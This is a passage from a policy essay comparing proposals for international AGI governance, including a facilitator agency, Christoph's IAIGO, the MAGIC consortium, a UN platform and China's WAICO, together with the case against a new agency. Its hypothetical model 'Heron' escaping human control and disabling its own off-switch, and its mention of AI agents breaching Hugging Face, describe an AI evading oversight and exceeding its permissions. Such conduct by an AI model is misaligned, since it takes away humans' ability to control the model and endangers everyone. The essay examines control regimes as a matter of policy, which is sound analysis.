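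The **industry council** should decide very little. Its members would know things that outsiders do not, such as which safety tests are practical and which near-misses never became public. They could help design the incident form and the confidentiality rules. The agency should publish their advice so that others can see when it follows the companies' wishes. It should also be careful about accepting money from these companies. WAICO may accept corporate contributions if its Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes, but an agency that assesses Heron should not accept money from Heron's developer.

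The **independent assessment board** would test models that developers or national regulators submit. It would decide whether a test was adequate and what the result was. If Heron's off-switch failed, the board would report the failure and Canada would decide how to respond. The board should also be free to announce that a company had refused to submit a model, since publicity is its only penalty. Another survey participant wanted auditors from countries not directly involved in AI, to avoid bias. Those countries tend to have few qualified evaluators, so the agency would have to train some first.

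The agency would not need all four bodies at once. WAICO will have only a Council and a Secretariat, though the Council can add other bodies. The agency could begin with a board, a small staff and a technical council, and set up the assessment board once enough developers were willing to submit models.

### What weakness buys

States could accept this agency sooner than one with power over them, because they would give up almost nothing. Canada, for example, could join without changing its laws or admitting inspectors, and leave if the agency proved useless. The founders could start with one task, such as writing a common form for reporting incidents, and add others as the agency gained experience.

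A weak agency is also harder to abuse. An agency that could halt Heron could halt it for a bad reason, perhaps because a powerful member wanted to protect a rival product. One that can only publish a critical report does less damage if a government captures it or its scientists are wrong. Several survey participants had similar worries. One asked who would regulate the regulators, and another expected AGI to become politicised if the UN had too much control.

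An agency that cannot compel developers to cooperate could still offer them incentives. One participant argued that compulsory registration would push developers to work in secret, and proposed giving those who volunteered for monitoring early access to advanced chips and research. This could attract a company short of chips, but would do little to attract a leading laboratory that already had plenty. The agency would also need some government or manufacturer to supply the chips and research.

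But a facilitator cannot stop a reckless developer. If Heron's maker ignored the tests and Canada did nothing, the agency could only make that public. One of the two comments in favour of a declarative agency conceded that it would have no effect on bad actors. Chesterman and Hall complain that leading companies resist outside scrutiny, and write that voluntary commitments "cannot substitute for public authority". But their agency would have no authority over those companies either. It could help national regulators use their own authority, which helps only where a regulator is willing to act.

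Chesterman made this objection himself in 2021, when he wrote that proposals for a less formal start lacked "normative teeth". His 2026 proposal is much closer to the ones he was criticising. The agency he proposed in 2021 had the same name, but he modelled it on the IAEA and wanted it to help enforce global "red lines" against uncontrollable AI and some autonomous weapons.

### From advice to obligation

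The usual reply is that a facilitator can become more powerful over time. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) argues this in detail, and an early version of it was one of the proposals Chesterman had in mind. Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, wanted an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would begin informally, with non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards, and might acquire firmer powers later.

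Under one definition, law is "hard" when its rules are legally binding, they are precise or can be made precise, and a third party has the authority to interpret and enforce them. "Soft" law is weaker in at least one of these respects. An agency could therefore help harden a rule in steps. For incident reports, it might first define exactly what counts as an incident. States might later make reporting compulsory, and later still let an outside body rule on whether a state had complied.

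Erdélyi and Goldsmith then work through six trade-offs. In each, they find reasons to start soft, even where harder arrangements may eventually be better.

| Choice | Why start soft | What could justify hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible or binding commitments | Nobody can predict how AI will change | Violations are hard to detect |
| State autonomy or delegated authority | AI affects national security | States have strong incentives to cheat |
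| Closely held or shared information | States guard powerful technologies | Others need information to check compliance |
| Low initial or low long-term costs | Powerful states disagree, and action is urgent | Standard procedures become worthwhile once states agree |
| Minimal or complex administration | Purpose and membership are unsettled | Binding rules need oversight and dispute resolution |
| Managing uncertainty or routine | The problems are new | States develop shared ideas and solutions |

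The reasons given for hardening are mostly reasons why states should do it, not evidence that they will. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's main precedent is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which took 47 years to develop into the World Trade Organization and contained binding limits on tariffs from the start. They also acknowledge that some bodies succeed while staying informal, such as the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks. A facilitator might therefore grow into a formal body or stay informal permanently.

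Nuclear safety is a closer precedent. The IAEA's safety standards were not binding, though many states relied on them when writing national rules. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states turned some of this soft law into treaties, as Chesterman describes. Within five months they adopted a duty to give early notice of nuclear accidents, but they did not adopt a general convention on nuclear safety until 1994.

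The Chernobyl disaster drove this change, and supporters of a facilitator disagree with others about what to conclude from such cases. Chatham House (2026) considers international coordination on AI close to impossible at present and advises states and companies to prepare for action after a crisis. Chesterman and Hall think that waiting for a crisis would already be a failure. The two positions are fairly compatible in practice, because an existing agency would have evaluators, contacts and a reporting system ready when governments suddenly wanted stronger rules. However, people could contain Chernobyl and learn from it, whereas if Heron permanently escaped human control, it would be too late to apply the lesson.

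The founders could make the agency's growth less dependent on disaster. Huang suggests a framework convention, which states would extend through protocols as they reached agreement. In his 2021 paper, Chesterman suggested that states accept the principle of human control over AI and periodically review progress towards general AI, reconsidering each time whether to limit further research. A facilitator could organise those reviews without the power to impose their results. Its founding agreement could also oblige members to open talks on binding rules after specified findings, such as repeated failures of off-switches in independent tests.

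## The agency as central authority

Supporters of a central authority argue that one unsafe AGI anywhere could endanger everyone. If an AGI licensed only by Canada escaped human control, people in Kenya would be in as much danger as people in Canada, however well Kenya regulated its own companies. These supporters conclude that no state should be able to license an AGI alone.

A central authority is safer than national regulators only if it approves fewer AGI systems or judges them better. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten countries license AGI, and each has a 2% chance over a decade of approving a system that causes a catastrophe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 18%. A single agency with the same 2% chance would lower the risk to 2%, which is the appeal of centralizing. But if that agency took over all ten countries' applications and judged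 them no better, the risk would still be about 18%. This is why supporters of a central authority usually want a moratorium as well.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that an AI system might improve rapidly during training, so an audit of the finished model could come too late. Christoph argues in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (2024) that countries and companies racing towards AGI will put speed before safety. A ban covering all of them would remove the fear that a rival was about to get ahead, provided everyone believed it was working.

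### Christoph's agency

Joel Christoph, of the European University Institute, proposed IAIGO in a plan he wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. IAIGO would rest on a treaty, operate under UN auspices and take five to seven years to build. Its three mandates would be to enforce a global moratorium on unauthorised AGI development, to coordinate a joint research programme, and to control the deployment of AGI and the distribution of its benefits. Christoph defines AGI as AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level across multiple cognitive domains.

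He divides the work among four bodies:

- The **General Assembly** sets strategy, approves the budget and elects the Executive Council. Companies and civil society groups vote in it alongside states.
- The **Executive Council** enforces the rules and responds to emergencies. Leading AI nations and company leaders sit on it, with rotating members from other regions.
- The **Scientific Advisory Board** writes safety tests and, despite its name, can approve or reject research proposals.
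- The **Ethics and Equity Commission** writes ethical guidelines and plans how to share the benefits of AGI.

Long before it had a product to sell, Heron's developer would have to submit a proposal explaining how it would contain Heron and when it would halt development. Both the Board and the Commission would have to approve the proposal. IAIGO would require tests throughout development and certify the finished system before release. To pass, Heron would have to follow its ethical constraints in more than 99.99% of 10,000 test scenarios and obey every emergency shutdown command. It would also spend at least three months under observation.

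To exceed the 99.99% standard, Heron would have to pass all 10,000 scenarios, because a single failure would give it exactly 99.99%. Even a perfect score would show, with 95% confidence, only that Heron's failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000 in situations like those in the test. If Heron then made a million decisions a day, it could still fail almost 300 times daily.

To find developers who never applied, IAIGO would keep a global registry of the sale, allocation and use of high-performance computing hardware. Cloud companies and chip makers would supply the data, and software would flag unusual activity. Inspectors would visit high-risk sites every quarter and others once a year, and 30% of all visits would be unannounced. Christoph sorts violations into three tiers.

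| Tier | Examples | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorised AGI development, deliberate evasion of monitoring | Restricted access to computing, fines, possible prosecution |
| 2 | Failure to report significant computing use, incomplete safety procedures | Compulsory audit, temporary suspension of research, fines |
| 3 | Late reports, minor procedural lapses | Corrective plan, closer monitoring |

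Training Heron in secret would be a Tier 1 violation. Its developer could regain access to computing by complying fully for 24 months and opening its research to IAIGO. It could also appeal to an independent panel. Christoph provides a nine-judge tribunal for wider disputes. IAIGO would have no police or prisons, so any prosecution would presumably fall to Canada. Christoph relies on the UN Security Council to deal with a state that refused to cooperate.

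### Who would hold the votes

Christoph wants the leading AI powers to have influence "commensurate with their capabilities", but the base votes he proposes give them very little. A first-tier state, meaning one with advanced AI, gets 100 votes, a second-tier state 50 and a third-tier state 25. Companies and civil society groups share 200. Christoph does not list the states in each tier, but if all 193 UN members joined, with five in the first tier and 30 in the second, the first tier would hold about 8% of the base votes.

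| Group | Members | Base votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-tier states | 5 | 500 | 8.1% |
| Second-tier states | 30 | 1,500 | 24.4% |
| Third-tier states | 158 | 3,950 | 64.2% |
| Companies and civil society | Not fixed | 200 | 3.3% |
| Total | | 6,150 | 100% |

The United States and China would each have 1.6% of the votes, the same share as four third-tier states combined. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of all votes. The third-tier states, companies and civil society groups would together have 67.5%, so on base votes alone they could pass a critical decision even if every country in the top two tiers opposed it.

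Bonus votes would change this, but Christoph does not say how many there would be. First-tier states get them for their technological contributions and second-tier states for their population. For the five leaders to block a critical decision together, each would need about 465 bonus votes, even if the second tier received none. The size of the bonus would therefore largely decide who controlled IAIGO.

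Christoph also proposes that no member or coalition may exercise more than 40% of the total voting power. Critical decisions need at least two-thirds of the votes, so if all members who vote the same way count as a coalition, the cap makes these decisions impossible. It would also prevent a simple majority on procedural matters. Christoph presumably meant to stop a permanent bloc from dominating. If the cap applied to each tier, for example, the third tier's share would fall from 64% to 40%, and the five leaders' share would rise to nearly 14%. The treaty would have to define a coalition, and states that always voted together could still deny that they were one.

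Christoph says in one place that the Executive Council decides by qualified majority, to avoid vetoes, and in another that it usually requires consensus, which would give every member a veto. Under a consensus rule, the United States or China could protect its own companies from any penalty that needed a Council decision.

### Where the compute threshold falls

IAIGO would monitor any training run above 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10²² operations (FLOP). A petaflop-day is the number of operations a computer completes in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

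This threshold is very low. OpenAI reported that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took about 3,640 petaflop-days to train, and nobody considers GPT-3 an AGI. The table compares the threshold with GPT-3, estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train AI models, and two other regulatory thresholds.

| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of IAIGO's threshold |
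|---|---|---|
| IAIGO's threshold | 8.6 × 10²² | 1 |
| EU line for general-purpose AI | 10²³ | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.6 |
| MAGIC's proposed ban | 10²⁴ | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 240 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,800 |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run in an undated summary by Epoch AI. Newer models have probably used more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It also estimates that the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a training run using the whole data centre at full theoretical speed would cross IAIGO's threshold in about a minute.

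Christoph uses the threshold in two ways, with different consequences. In his introduction, it helps define AGI development, which would put GPT-3 and hundreds of later models under the moratorium. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, all of which would also exceed Christoph's threshold. In his appendix, developers only have to report runs above the threshold. A low threshold makes more sense for reporting, though IAIGO would have to read many reports about harmless models. The EU uses a similar figure only to decide which models normally count as general-purpose AI, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a summary by a digital policy project.

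Raising the threshold would not solve the problem for long. Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, so a limit that is safe today may be too high in a few years. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower their limit over time. Epoch AI, however, warns that unless regulators raise a threshold, the number of models above it will grow rapidly, and projected more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030. A central authority could use training compute to decide which developers to question, and base any decision to stop them on tests of what their models can do. Christoph's review and certification process could include such tests, but he would have to stop treating 8.6 × 10²² FLOP as a sign of AGI.

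### A single laboratory

MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, so Heron's developer could not build Heron at all, whereas under Christoph's plan it could apply for approval. Members would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP outside MAGIC and order cloud companies to block them. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not join or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue.

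When Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the limit, GPT-4 had already used about 20 times as much computing power as it allowed. They wanted MAGIC to begin with models of roughly that strength and look for designs that were equally capable, easier to interpret and provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable models; otherwise, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough.

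Nobody knows how to provide such a proof, which is also the main problem with the Millennium Project's certifier. A monopoly could cope with failure better than a company. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to be less capable or slower to develop, a drawback they call a "safety tax". A company that accepts this drawback loses customers to less careful rivals. MAGIC would have no rivals, though its member states might grow impatient for the benefits they joined to get.

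Those benefits would come first from narrow scientific systems, such as ones used to develop medical treatments. MAGIC could share the results with all members at little cost. It would work on powerful general systems only later, if it judged its technology safe enough, and members would then divide the economic gains.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that one centre might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Methods for making small models safer might also make the largest models more powerful if they leaked, so MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. The paper does not discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. It describes a scenario in which the United States and a few other countries first impose national moratoriums and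 then turn them into a treaty.

### A UN platform with growing powers

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) takes a more gradual approach. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation whose founders include Alibaba, Tencent, two Chinese internet bodies and the GSMA, the mobile phone industry's global association.

Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the project. According to China Daily (2025), Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is a research professor who directs a programme on the future of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh is at Cambridge, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. The much longer list of experts and contributors includes employees of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, a Russian academic, and Wendy Hall,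 who later co-wrote the proposal for a facilitator.

Under this proposal, the General Assembly would give a mandate to a global AI safety and governance platform built around the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The platform would coordinate the agencies that already work on AI, host deliberations and set standards. It would also have "necessary implementation and oversight authority", and international conventions could gradually impose obligations on member states. The platform would be modelled mostly on existing regimes, such as civil aviation standards and the peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

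The platform would at first look more like a facilitator than a central authority. The General Assembly cannot give it power over states, so any such power would have to come from later conventions. The proposal does not include a draft convention or a timetable, but an appendix indicates where the process might lead. It recommends emergency procedures through which countries could jointly suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of models and freeze financial flows.

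The UN platform document criticises export controls and "technological blockades", and presents China's plan for WAICO as a contribution to global governance. It probably gives a fair idea of what Beijing could accept, although it is not an official Chinese proposal. The document's objection to export controls would probably extend to MAGIC, which would use them to enforce its monopoly.

### The Baruch Plan

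Critics of central authority often cite the failed Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on behalf of the United States in June 1946. The plan would have created an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and to license and inspect the rest. No state could have used a Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would have given them up once the controls were working.

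The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The negotiations stalled, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. When states created the IAEA in 1957, they gave it inspectors but not ownership of the world's nuclear industry.

Deciding who concedes first would be just as awkward for AGI. American companies would have to stop before Washington was sure that China had stopped, or China would have to accept controls while the United States kept its lead. Christoph draws lessons from the League of Nations, the Manhattan Project and the IAEA but does not discuss the Baruch Plan, which IAIGO resembles more closely. He offers countries more than Baruch did. The United States and China might jointly lead verification, major powers would get preferential access to research facilities, and hesitant countries could observe before joining.

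### Power in one place

A central authority could also be dangerous if it succeeded. It might control the most powerful technology in the world, and a government, company or group of officials that captured the authority would have no equal rival. Christoph answers that AGI could concentrate power anyway, in the few companies or countries that build it. This is a good reply if the alternative is a single dominant laboratory, but a weaker one if several companies and governments would otherwise keep one another in check.

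IAIGO has the most safeguards of the three plans. Its officials would serve limited terms, independent firms would audit its accounts every quarter, and a watchdog committee with civil society members would look for undue influence by companies. The 40% cap is also meant to prevent domination, but it would not work as written. Christoph recognises the danger of corporate capture and promises strict rules on conflicts of interest, yet he gives company leaders seats on the Council that would punish their companies. He also expects private partnerships to supply a quarter of the initial budget.

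The emergency powers are more worrying. IAIGO could shut down an AGI or restrict computing across the world if the Council's Chair and two Deputy Chairs agreed, and the full Council would review the decision within 48 hours. Elsewhere, Christoph requires the agreement of two-thirds of the available Council members and a review within seven days. Three people may be enough to stop one runaway system quickly, but they are too few to shut down much of the world's AI industry. The treaty could let them halt a single system and require the two-thirds vote for any global action.

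IAIGO would also coordinate its own AGI research while regulating other developers' work, so it would have reasons to approve its own projects and find fault with competitors. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split it up in 1974. Christoph's outside auditors would help, but the same organisation would still write the rules and depend on the success of its research programme.

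MAGIC would concentrate power further, with fewer protections. Hausenloy and colleagues propose open membership, shared benefits and a neutral location, perhaps Singapore, but no voting rules, court or outside auditor. Their security measures include isolated research teams and secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. These might prevent theft, but they would also make it harder for an employee to report a director who misused the technology. Most member states would have no access to the advanced research and could not easily tell whether MAGIC was obeying its own limits.

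The UN platform has the best protection against early abuse, because states would be bound only by conventions they had ratified. The World Internet Conference report also recommends hearings on major decisions, so that countries could challenge a biased process, but it does not say who could order an emergency halt or where a country could appeal against one.

An agency that could forbid AGI but not build it would be less dangerous than IAIGO or MAGIC, since anyone who took control of it would gain only the power to block AGI. It would also have less to offer smaller countries, which both Christoph and Hausenloy et al. hope to attract by offering them a share of the benefits.

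## The case against a new UN agency

Opponents of a new UN agency for AGI favor different alternatives. Some would give the work to existing UN agencies, others would wait until the danger is clearer, and others would rather work outside the UN. Critics often fail to distinguish these positions, although an argument for one can count against another. For example, someone who thinks the UN is too slow to create a good agency has little reason to trust its existing agencies with the work.

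### Using the agencies that exist

Ryan Nabil, a technology policy analyst, argued in 2023 that existing international agencies should handle AI, each in its own field. The best argument for this is that the harm an AI can do depends on what people use it for. If airlines used an AI system to schedule repairs, aviation engineers would be most likely to notice a dangerous schedule. The International Civil Aviation Organization already works with national regulators who employ such engineers and can ground an aircraft. A new agency would have to build those relationships from nothing.

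The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) favoured a "networked approach", in which each UN body keeps its mandate and coordinates with the others. A working group of more than 40 UN bodies, led by the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, wrote it as advice for the UN. The group argued that new treaties and institutions develop slowly compared with AI, and that UN bodies already had experience of most of the functions needed, from setting standards to monitoring. It also warned that AI is more decentralised than aviation, shipping or nuclear energy, so the inspection methods used in those fields may not transfer easily.

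These bodies had a stake in the outcome, since a new agency would compete with them for money and mandates. They also recommended that the UN system invest in its own AI expertise, which suggests that it didn't have enough. But their point about time is hard to dismiss, and they are probably right about AI that does one job in one industry. For example, health regulators can regulate software that reads X-rays without help from an AGI agency.

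### Waiting for clearer danger

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, about 40 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Their terms of reference included considering a new international agency. In the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they wrote that they "do not currently recommend establishing such an agency". They recommended seven other things:

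- a scientific panel to report each year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks
- a policy dialogue between governments and other interested groups, twice a year
- a standards exchange to keep a register of definitions and find gaps
- a network of centres to train officials and share computing power and data
- a global fund to help countries that cannot afford computing power, models or data
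- a common framework for AI training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

The General Assembly has since created the panel and the dialogue. None of the seven would have the power to license, inspect or forbid anything.

One of the Advisory Body's reasons was that large international institutions are hard to build. It also thought the usual models suited AI poorly. The IAEA deals with specific materials and with weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, but the Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither. Civil aviation is clearly separate from military aviation, but general-purpose AI has no clear boundary between civilian and military uses.

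Waiting also lets governments learn what they need to regulate. An agency founded in 2024 might have organised itself around chatbots, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Its founders would then have had to renegotiate its mandate or interpret it more broadly.

The Advisory Body did not rule out an agency for good. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, it thought states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce. It suggested three possible thresholds:

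- the prospect that someone would develop AI that nobody could control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state
- signs that AI was becoming superintelligent

The Hugging Face breach and the Scientific Panel's findings on loss of control make the prospect of uncontrollable AI look real enough to take into account. Someone who accepted the Advisory Body's reasoning in 2024 could therefore still accept it and support an agency today, because the facts have changed. Two Advisory Body members have since backed more ambitious institutions. Wendy Hall did so with Chesterman, and Zeng Yi did so through the World Internet Conference's proposal.

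However, the Advisory Body offered the thresholds only as possibilities and left the decision to states. No one is responsible for declaring that a threshold has been crossed. The Advisory Body suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question, but the Panel that the General Assembly created may not prescribe policy. The Advisory Body also admitted that AI is so fast and opaque that governments that wait for a visible threat may act too late. This is a serious problem for a policy of waiting, and monitoring by a few experts does not solve it unless governments have agreed beforehand how to respond to a warning.

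### Working outside the UN

Cameron Kerry, of the Brookings Institution, argued in 2024 for governing AI through networks and smaller groups instead of a central UN body. A small group can start at once, with members that understand the subject, and does not have to satisfy the most reluctant government in the General Assembly. The Advisory Body itself pointed to two examples from finance, neither of which needed a treaty. The G7 established the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and in 2009 the G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks to the world's financial system.

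Government institutes that test advanced AI models work together in an international network. Its ten founding members, which launched it in November 2024, are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes develop common methods and test models together. Some have agreements with leading developers to examine models before release, which is more access than a new UN agency could expect for years. But the network cannot require a developer to submit a model or delay its release, and China is not a member.

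The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind want something stronger. In June 2026 they called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). On 1 July Sam Altman called in the Financial Times for "a US-led international forum that establishes accepted standards", as quoted in Wright's *America First* (2026). The forum would also analyse AI's capabilities and risks, and give countries and companies that followed the rules access to the technology.

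InternetUA's *OpenAI обговорює передачу 5% компанії уряду США* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the proposal, describes how the forum might work. Countries would join by accepting common rules, and companies on their territory would undergo regular checks. Governments and independent technical experts could sit on the forum, which might also limit commercial pressure on the laboratories to cut corners. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that OpenAI asked the United States in September to lead global standards for frontier and self-improving AI. Self-improving AI is close to what Glenn calls mid AGI.

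In theory, Altman's forum would be more powerful than the UN agency that Chesterman and Hall proposed in reply. It would act as a certifier, and those that complied would get access to the best models as a reward. It might also suit a US government that opposes global governance of AI.

The reward would be a much weaker incentive if countries could use Chinese models instead. It would also do little to restrain the United States, whose companies supply the models. InternetUA says OpenAI was holding preliminary talks about giving the US government a 5% stake. That stake would add to the government's conflict of interest, because it would lead the forum while profiting from the success of a company under inspection.

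### China's organisation

China's alternative, WAICO, is also outside the UN. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not a UN specialised agency, but its treaty commits it to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI, according to Magliveras. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

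WAICO is easy to join but has little to contribute on AGI. Its planned work is mostly about access to AI. It would train people, support joint research and open-source software, and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. Members' dues would be based on the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has a special class for the least developed countries. Dealing with AI's risks is one of WAICO's four purposes, but none of the functions that Magliveras lists involves licensing or inspecting AI. China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻, assured countries in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) that joining would not place "unnecessary" limits on their AI development.

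Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. Kenya also belongs to the network of AI institutes. India's World notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country has joined, and none is expected to. The organisation is part of a wider change in Chinese diplomacy. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes this change as a move from infrastructure and technical standards towards reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance.

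WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, cited in 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). China had just become the first country to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported. The treaty needs three ratifications, and in early December China's was still the only one publicly known. Xinhua's July headline announcing that mankind had created the organisation was therefore premature.

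### The trade-offs of a central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of trade, climate and other agreements to examine whether one institution should govern AI. They concluded that the answer depends on the institution's design, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than several separate ones. They wrote about AI in general, and some of the trade-offs they identified look different for AGI.

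A central body usually has more political power. The World Trade Organization's rules are so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental agreements have no central body, and they sometimes contradict one another. The treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged companies to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and states took almost 30 years to correct this. This supports creating a central body for AGI, because its rules would have to restrain some of the world's richest companies and strongest governments. But those same governments would have to give it that power. As Cihon and colleagues acknowledge, the WTO had American support, and its power may simply have been American power in another form.

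Centralisation is also more efficient. One secretariat costs less than several, and small countries and charities can follow one set of meetings more easily than ten. This matters especially for AGI, because few people can evaluate the most advanced models and separate agencies would compete to hire them. A network could gain some of this efficiency by sharing test results, as the AI institutes try to do.

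The best argument against a new agency for AGI is that it could take too long to create. States negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in three years, but it took another eight to enter into force. Trade talks slowed as more countries joined them. Nineteen countries agreed on a round of tariff cuts in eight months in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to complete the round that began in 1986. Cihon and colleagues expect progress to be hardest when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know more than governments. Both are true of AGI. If Glenn is right that self-improving AI will arrive in two to five years, an agency that took as long as the Kyoto Protocol would open too late.

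Recent AI treaties suggest that a smaller group does not guarantee a fast start. The Council of Europe, a mostly European human rights organisation, concluded a convention on AI in September 2024. Almost two years later nobody had ratified it, according to Magliveras. China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and had 29 signatures within a year, but the treaty requires very little of those who sign.

A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to capture only one institution, and its founders may lock in rules that soon become obsolete. It could discredit better proposals by failing publicly, or block them by surviving without achieving anything. The risk of obsolescence is greater for AGI than for most subjects, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in ten years. Founders could reduce it with expiry dates and scheduled renegotiations. Several bodies would be more resilient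 than one only if they did the same job, so that one could continue when another failed. No body currently has authority over AGI, so creating a central agency would not remove an existing backup.

Separate bodies also allow forum shopping, in which states or companies take an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Forum shopping can also do good, as when supporters of a ban on landmines left a stalled UN forum and got a treaty elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether it would help or harm AI governance. The harm seems likely to be larger for AGI, because a developer needs only one lenient forum and a mistake by that developer could affect everyone. This is a reason to have a common minimum standard, but a new agency would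 only add another forum if the existing ones did not defer to it.

The last trade-off is between broad membership and strict rules, because an agreement seldom has both. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew. Strict rules matter more for AGI, because only a few countries have companies that might build it. That is a reason to prefer a strict agreement among those countries to a universal agency with weak rules. But the group would have to include both the United States and China. The United States is not a member of WAICO, and China is unlikely to submit to inspections by an American-led forum.

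### Who is responsible for Heron?

Supporters of an agency reply that, with so many separate bodies, no one is responsible for the most dangerous systems. Suppose airlines, ports and hospitals all use Heron. ICAO could consider the effect on aircraft, the International Maritime Organization the effect on ships, and the World Health Organization the effect on patients. None of them would have the job of finding out whether Heron can disable its own off-switch. Heron would also fall outside every agency's field while the company was still training it and had no customers for it.

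Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from people who did not recommend an agency. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that many UN bodies touch on AI governance but none covers it comprehensively. Cihon and colleagues noted that international law did not clearly cover "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They recommended watching whether existing institutions would organise themselves to fill such gaps. More than six years later the gap remains, and Magliveras sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. Opponents could answer that six years is not long, since separate trade agreements took decades to merge into one system, but governments may not have that long with AGI.

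A second reply is that existing initiatives leave out most countries. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and found that 118 countries took part in none of them.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
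| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 61% |

The Advisory Body also pointed out that only seven countries took part in all seven initiatives, but one of these was a G7 statement, so no more than seven could have done so. The figure of 118 is more informative, though it is out of date. The Global Dialogue now gives every UN member a seat, and WAICO includes many countries from the regions that the earlier initiatives neglected. But most governments still have no say over the systems themselves. If Canada licensed Heron, Malawi's government could raise its concerns in Geneva, but nobody would have to show it the test results.

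Supporters who want an agency both to take responsibility for the most dangerous systems and to include every country have a harder case to make. Overseeing those systems would require strict rules, and including every country would create pressure to relax them. A treaty might achieve both aims by letting all states join, see safety findings and vote on standards, while placing the heaviest duties only on states where developers train the most capable models. Those states would probably want extra votes in return.

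The objections to a new agency are also much stronger against one for all AI than against one for AGI alone. Cihon and colleagues themselves mention that a central body could cover only a group of connected issues, such as high-level machine intelligence or large-scale computing. ICAO would remain responsible for AI in aircraft and the World Health Organization for AI in medicine, while the new agency would be responsible for the means of shutting down an AGI.

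## What subsidiarity would leave to states

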